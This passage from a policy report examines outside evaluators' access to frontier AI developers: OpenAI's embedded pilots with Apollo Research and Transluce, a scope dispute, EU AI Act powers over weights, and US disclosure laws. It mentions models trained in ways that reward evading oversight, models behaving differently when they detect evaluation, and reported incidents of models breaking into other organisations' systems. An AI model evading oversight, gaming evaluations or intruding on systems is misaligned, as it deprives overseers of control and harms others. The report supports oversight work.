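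OpenAI replied that access depends on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

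Matching access to the task is sensible. An evaluator reviewing alignment tests doesn't need the company's sales forecasts, and every extra document shared could leak. But evaluators often discover what they need only after they start, so it matters a great deal who decides what they can see. If OpenAI makes the final decision on every request, access can end up limited to what OpenAI thinks the evaluation needs.

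Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the assessments as meeting commitments it had made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The company may therefore have kept a weaker promise while falling short of Altman's. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether OpenAI is working towards the stronger promise or abandoning it.

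### The dispute over Apollo Research's scope

In early December, the dispute shifted from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo." Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

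The two statements may be partly compatible. Chen referred to initial access, and Apollo Research's work has two stages, so OpenAI may have meant to start with a small part of training and add more later. But Meinke's complaint was about the full scope, and OpenAI's announcement had promised selected "models" and "checkpoints", both plural, for the first stage alone. "Selected" gives OpenAI some latitude, but one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with that description.

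If Meinke is right, the restriction would seriously weaken the assessment. Suppose OpenAI uses three models internally, each with four stages of post-training, and one of those 12 stages rewards models for evading oversight. A team that sees one stage chosen at random has an 11 in 12 chance of missing the problem. It could say something useful about that stage, but very little about the general claim that training did not encourage subversion. The records of one training stage would also contain almost no evidence about how the models are used internally.

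In a memo, Nightingale similarly described the access as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". OpenAI and Apollo Research could fix this by narrowing the claims instead of widening the access. "We found no reward for subversion in this stage of this model's training" would be an honest conclusion from limited evidence. The worst outcome would be to keep the four broad claims and let readers assume the team had seen enough to judge them.

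Apollo Research strengthens its negotiating position by complaining publicly, and OpenAI gains credibility from having outsiders in the building. But Apollo Research would damage its own reputation by endorsing conclusions it couldn't support, which makes its complaint more believable. Its right to describe the limits of its work also allowed the public to hear about the problem less than a month after the announcement, instead of in a final report.

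### Rules that could prevent such disputes

In September, Charnock and colleagues had set out seven questions for an embedded assessment: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. Their answers are much more demanding than the terms of OpenAI's pilots.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
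| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | At least alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the agents' permissions and security controls | Subversion and its detection | Internal alignment tests |
| Information | The same access as employees in comparable roles | Selected records and approved staff | Selected tests, transcripts and documents |
| Duration | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks |
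| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports | One report |
| Redactions | Narrow, with a note on whether they matter to the conclusions | Confidential information, with a right to explain the effect | Non-public information, with a right to say if the effect was significant |

The redaction terms are fairly close to the recommendation, but access and duration differ from it much more. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly. An evaluator who approves a monitoring system in January can't say whether it still works in June, after the company has replaced the model and given its agents new permissions. Where continuous work isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues would temporarily accept periodic visits, with further investigations after serious incidents.

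Evaluators who have continuous access and spend years in a company's offices may become friendly with its staff, rely on its goodwill and hope to work there. The paper does not list this risk among its main challenges. Balesni's move from Apollo Research to OpenAI shows how small this field is, though nothing suggests that it affected an assessment. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A developer and evaluator could also rotate the people involved, though some of their knowledge of the company's systems would be lost.

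The recommendation most relevant to the December dispute is that a developer should explain each refusal. An evaluator could then challenge the reason, for example by offering to read sensitive records on a supervised machine if OpenAI was worried about leaks. OpenAI and Apollo Research would have had less to argue about if they had agreed in advance which training stages were in scope and on what grounds OpenAI could withhold others.

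Some disagreements will remain even with good rules. Transluce can take its disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that a senior employee be formally accountable for the company's response, and that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. If a company's own oversight fails to deal with a particularly serious problem, they want evaluators to be able to take it to a government body. The confidentiality agreement would have to permit this, and the body would need staff who can assess the evidence.

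## What laws and industry codes oblige developers to grant

Developers chose to grant nearly all the access evaluators have had so far. Among the main European and American rules on frontier AI, only the EU's AI Act lets anyone demand access to a developer's weights, and only the European Commission can make that demand.

| Text | Legal force | Outside access | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
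| AI Act, Article 92, and its implementing regulation | Binding on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission can demand it | Listed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, and a way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not listed |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators | Mentioned only as something to protect |
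| New York's RAISE Act | Binding, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| US federal testing agreements | Voluntary | Government tests before and after release | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| White House accord | Signed commitment | OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards it | Not mentioned in those assessments' terms |

### What signatories of the EU code promise

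The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

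Appendix 3.4 of the code lists what a team needs to evaluate a model, including access to its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The team should also get the system prompt, relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering support. Appendix 3.5 extends all of this to independent outside evaluators, so in principle they should be as well equipped as the developer's own staff.

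The list of internals comes with the qualifier "as appropriate". The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer that wants to withhold activations therefore has to argue that the evaluation doesn't need them.

But the code does not specify what access each kind of test requires, and the developer is the first to judge this. It could decide that benchmark questions are enough to assess a cyber risk, give the outside evaluator an ordinary interface, and claim to have complied. Charnock and colleagues proposed AL1 to AL3 partly to fill this gap.

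Fine-tuning isn't on the list, but evaluators have a good claim to it. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to be at least as strong as that of the attackers in the risk scenario, and gives fine-tuning as one way to achieve this. Outside evaluations must meet the same standard, and an evaluator limited to prompts could hardly meet it if customers can fine-tune the model.

An evaluator would have a weak argument under the code for access to the base model. It could argue that a model with no safety training literally has the fewest safeguards, but the code's own example is a helpful-only model, and the glossary treats versions with few safeguards as counterparts of the most advanced ones. A developer could reasonably reply that a base model isn't such a counterpart because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Even if the evaluator's argument succeeded, it would support a claim to query the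 base model, but not necessarily to compute on its weights.

The code's security appendix makes it hard to give evaluators a copy of unreleased weights. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores the weights and prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain read or write access, and Appendix 3.5 keeps that requirement for outside evaluations. These rules don't prevent evaluators from running computations on the developer's machines. The code also calls for confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, "as appropriate".

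Signatories promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. This benefits evaluators with secret tests, though compliance is not easy to check.

A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that the developer is entitled to treat as safe. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This should exempt small updates but not a new flagship model.

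A signatory can also go ahead without external evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could become a loophole, because if a developer offers poor terms, every qualified evaluator may decline.

### How long evaluators get

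The code also requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

In practice, evaluators have had much less time than this. Anthropic had signed the code before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with the model. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If those were calendar days, at most six were working days, less than a third of the code's figure. The embedded assessments of 2026 examined companies' practices or incidents, so they don't show that evaluators now get longer to test a model before release.

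These short periods don't prove that anyone broke the code. The 20 days are only an example, so a developer could argue that a familiar test on a familiar kind of model takes less time. That argument is weaker for new tests, and weaker still for tests of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

Frequent releases make evaluations hard for developers to schedule. If a company releases a new version every eight weeks, a four-week evaluation of the final model takes up half of each cycle. The company could shorten the delay by giving evaluators earlier checkpoints, so they can design and debug their tests before the final version exists. The exemption for similarly safe models would also mean that developers don't need a new evaluation after every minor update.

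Outside evaluators have been short of access as well as time. In April 2026, nine months after the code listed activations and gradients, the Future of Life Institute (2026) cited research showing that these evaluators typically could not examine either.

### The Commission's power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the power to evaluate them whether or not the developer signed the code. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can do this either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

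The Act mentions access through interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code, but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for carrying out such evaluations. Article 2 lets the Commission request access to model weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, which seems to cover reading activations and steering the model. The access can include every level that the developer gives its employees.

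This goes well beyond the published terms of OpenAI's embedded pilots. It also creates a legal counterpart to "employee-like access" in which the Commission, rather than the developer, decides what the evaluation needs.

The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy. Each decision must state the technical means and conditions of access, which must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission could therefore ask to run its own computations on the developer's servers, and a developer ordered to hand over a copy could reasonably object that the tests don't require one.

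The base model isn't mentioned either, but the developer has to provide every element of the model that the evaluation needs. If the Commission wanted to know whether post-training had removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it, it could plausibly argue that the pretrained checkpoint was one of those elements.

The Commission can also make the developer disable logs that would record what the evaluators did. This protects secret tests better than the code's promise does, since the developer wouldn't collect the records at all. But it also weakens security, because the developer might need the same logs to detect a stolen evaluator login.

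Private evaluators could benefit from these powers if the Commission appointed them as independent experts. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with that or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. But the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, gained it by working with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced evaluators and ones without ties to developers. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

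A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement.

### Has the Commission used it?

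The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises a report that the requests covered protection against model theft, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and how developers follow up the evaluators' recommendations.

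The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

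Every step reported by then was a request for information, which the Act treats as a stage before evaluation. In November, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders, urging them to make sure that evaluations followed and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their letter suggests that they did not think the Commission had yet used its power to demand access.

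If it does, it may face a legal challenge. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts them outside the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the weights of a model on the market but might have no power over one that a company uses only internally. Several of the most serious concerns about subversion involve such internal models.

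The Commission also needs people who can use the access. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to examine one model closely, but probably not every new frontier model, so the Commission may have to rely heavily on the outside experts.

### The United States relies on disclosure and agreements

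California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

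SB 53 doesn't oblige a developer to give third-party evaluators any particular access. A company could truthfully report that an outside team spent three days with the public interface, or that no outsider took part. Disclosure may still improve access, because customers and journalists can compare companies and ask why one allows less than another. The law mentions weights as something developers must secure against theft and tampering.

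Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't entitle outside evaluators to the weights.

In the US, developers give the federal government access under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their major new models before and after release. The government's announcement did not mention weights. A company that withdrew from its agreement would lose goodwill but wouldn't break a law.

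The White House accord of 2026 is also an agreement. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards the accord but hasn't promised the assessors base weights, so it evidently doesn't think the accord requires developers to share them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a common minimum with AEF-1, a standard that sets conditions for access, independence and transparency. No developer has to follow it, but if enough evaluators acted together, they could use it to refuse work on worse terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats outside assessment as a complement to developers' own testing, which leaves developers free to decide how much an outsider sees.

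### Who has to keep the secrets

The EU's texts mostly allow evaluators to see trade secrets but restrict what they may do with them. Under the code, an outside evaluator that needs commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. Experts appointed by the Commission have a similar duty, and the Commission can dismiss any who fail to keep the information secure. The developer can object to an expert it thinks lacks the required independence. If the Commission opens proceedings, it generally can't disclose business secrets from the documents it obtains, except to the outside lawyers and technical experts of a company defending itself, under strict terms.

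The state laws instead let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California requires the developer to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. This leaves a record for a later investigation, but an evaluator reading the document at the time of release can't see the redacted material.

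US law makes it a crime for CAISI's staff, as federal employees, to disclose without authorisation trade secrets they learn in their work. This should make companies more willing to share sensitive material with CAISI than with a small non-profit, but it also limits what CAISI can tell the public.

Confidentiality can weaken an evaluation even when the evaluator has seen everything it needs. The EU code's definition of an independent evaluator requires freedom from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations", but doesn't mention publishing them. OpenAI's right to block publication of some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore be compatible with the code.

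### When a government restricts the model

A government can also cut off evaluators when it restricts who may use a model. The US order of 12 June 2026 suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Unless such an order exempts evaluators, it bars most staff of the UK and Singaporean institutes, and any foreign nationals working for an American non-profit, from even prompting the model, as well as from examining its weights.

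Voluntary arrangements are especially vulnerable to an American order against granting access. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. The AI Act gives the Commission a right to demand access, but it can't cancel an American order. A developer subject to both could face a European fine for refusing access or American penalties for granting it, and might withdraw the model from the EU instead.

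To avoid the conflict, the Commission could try to appoint US citizens as experts and have them work on the developer's premises. The Commission would still need the US government's consent if the order also restricted what those experts could report to it.
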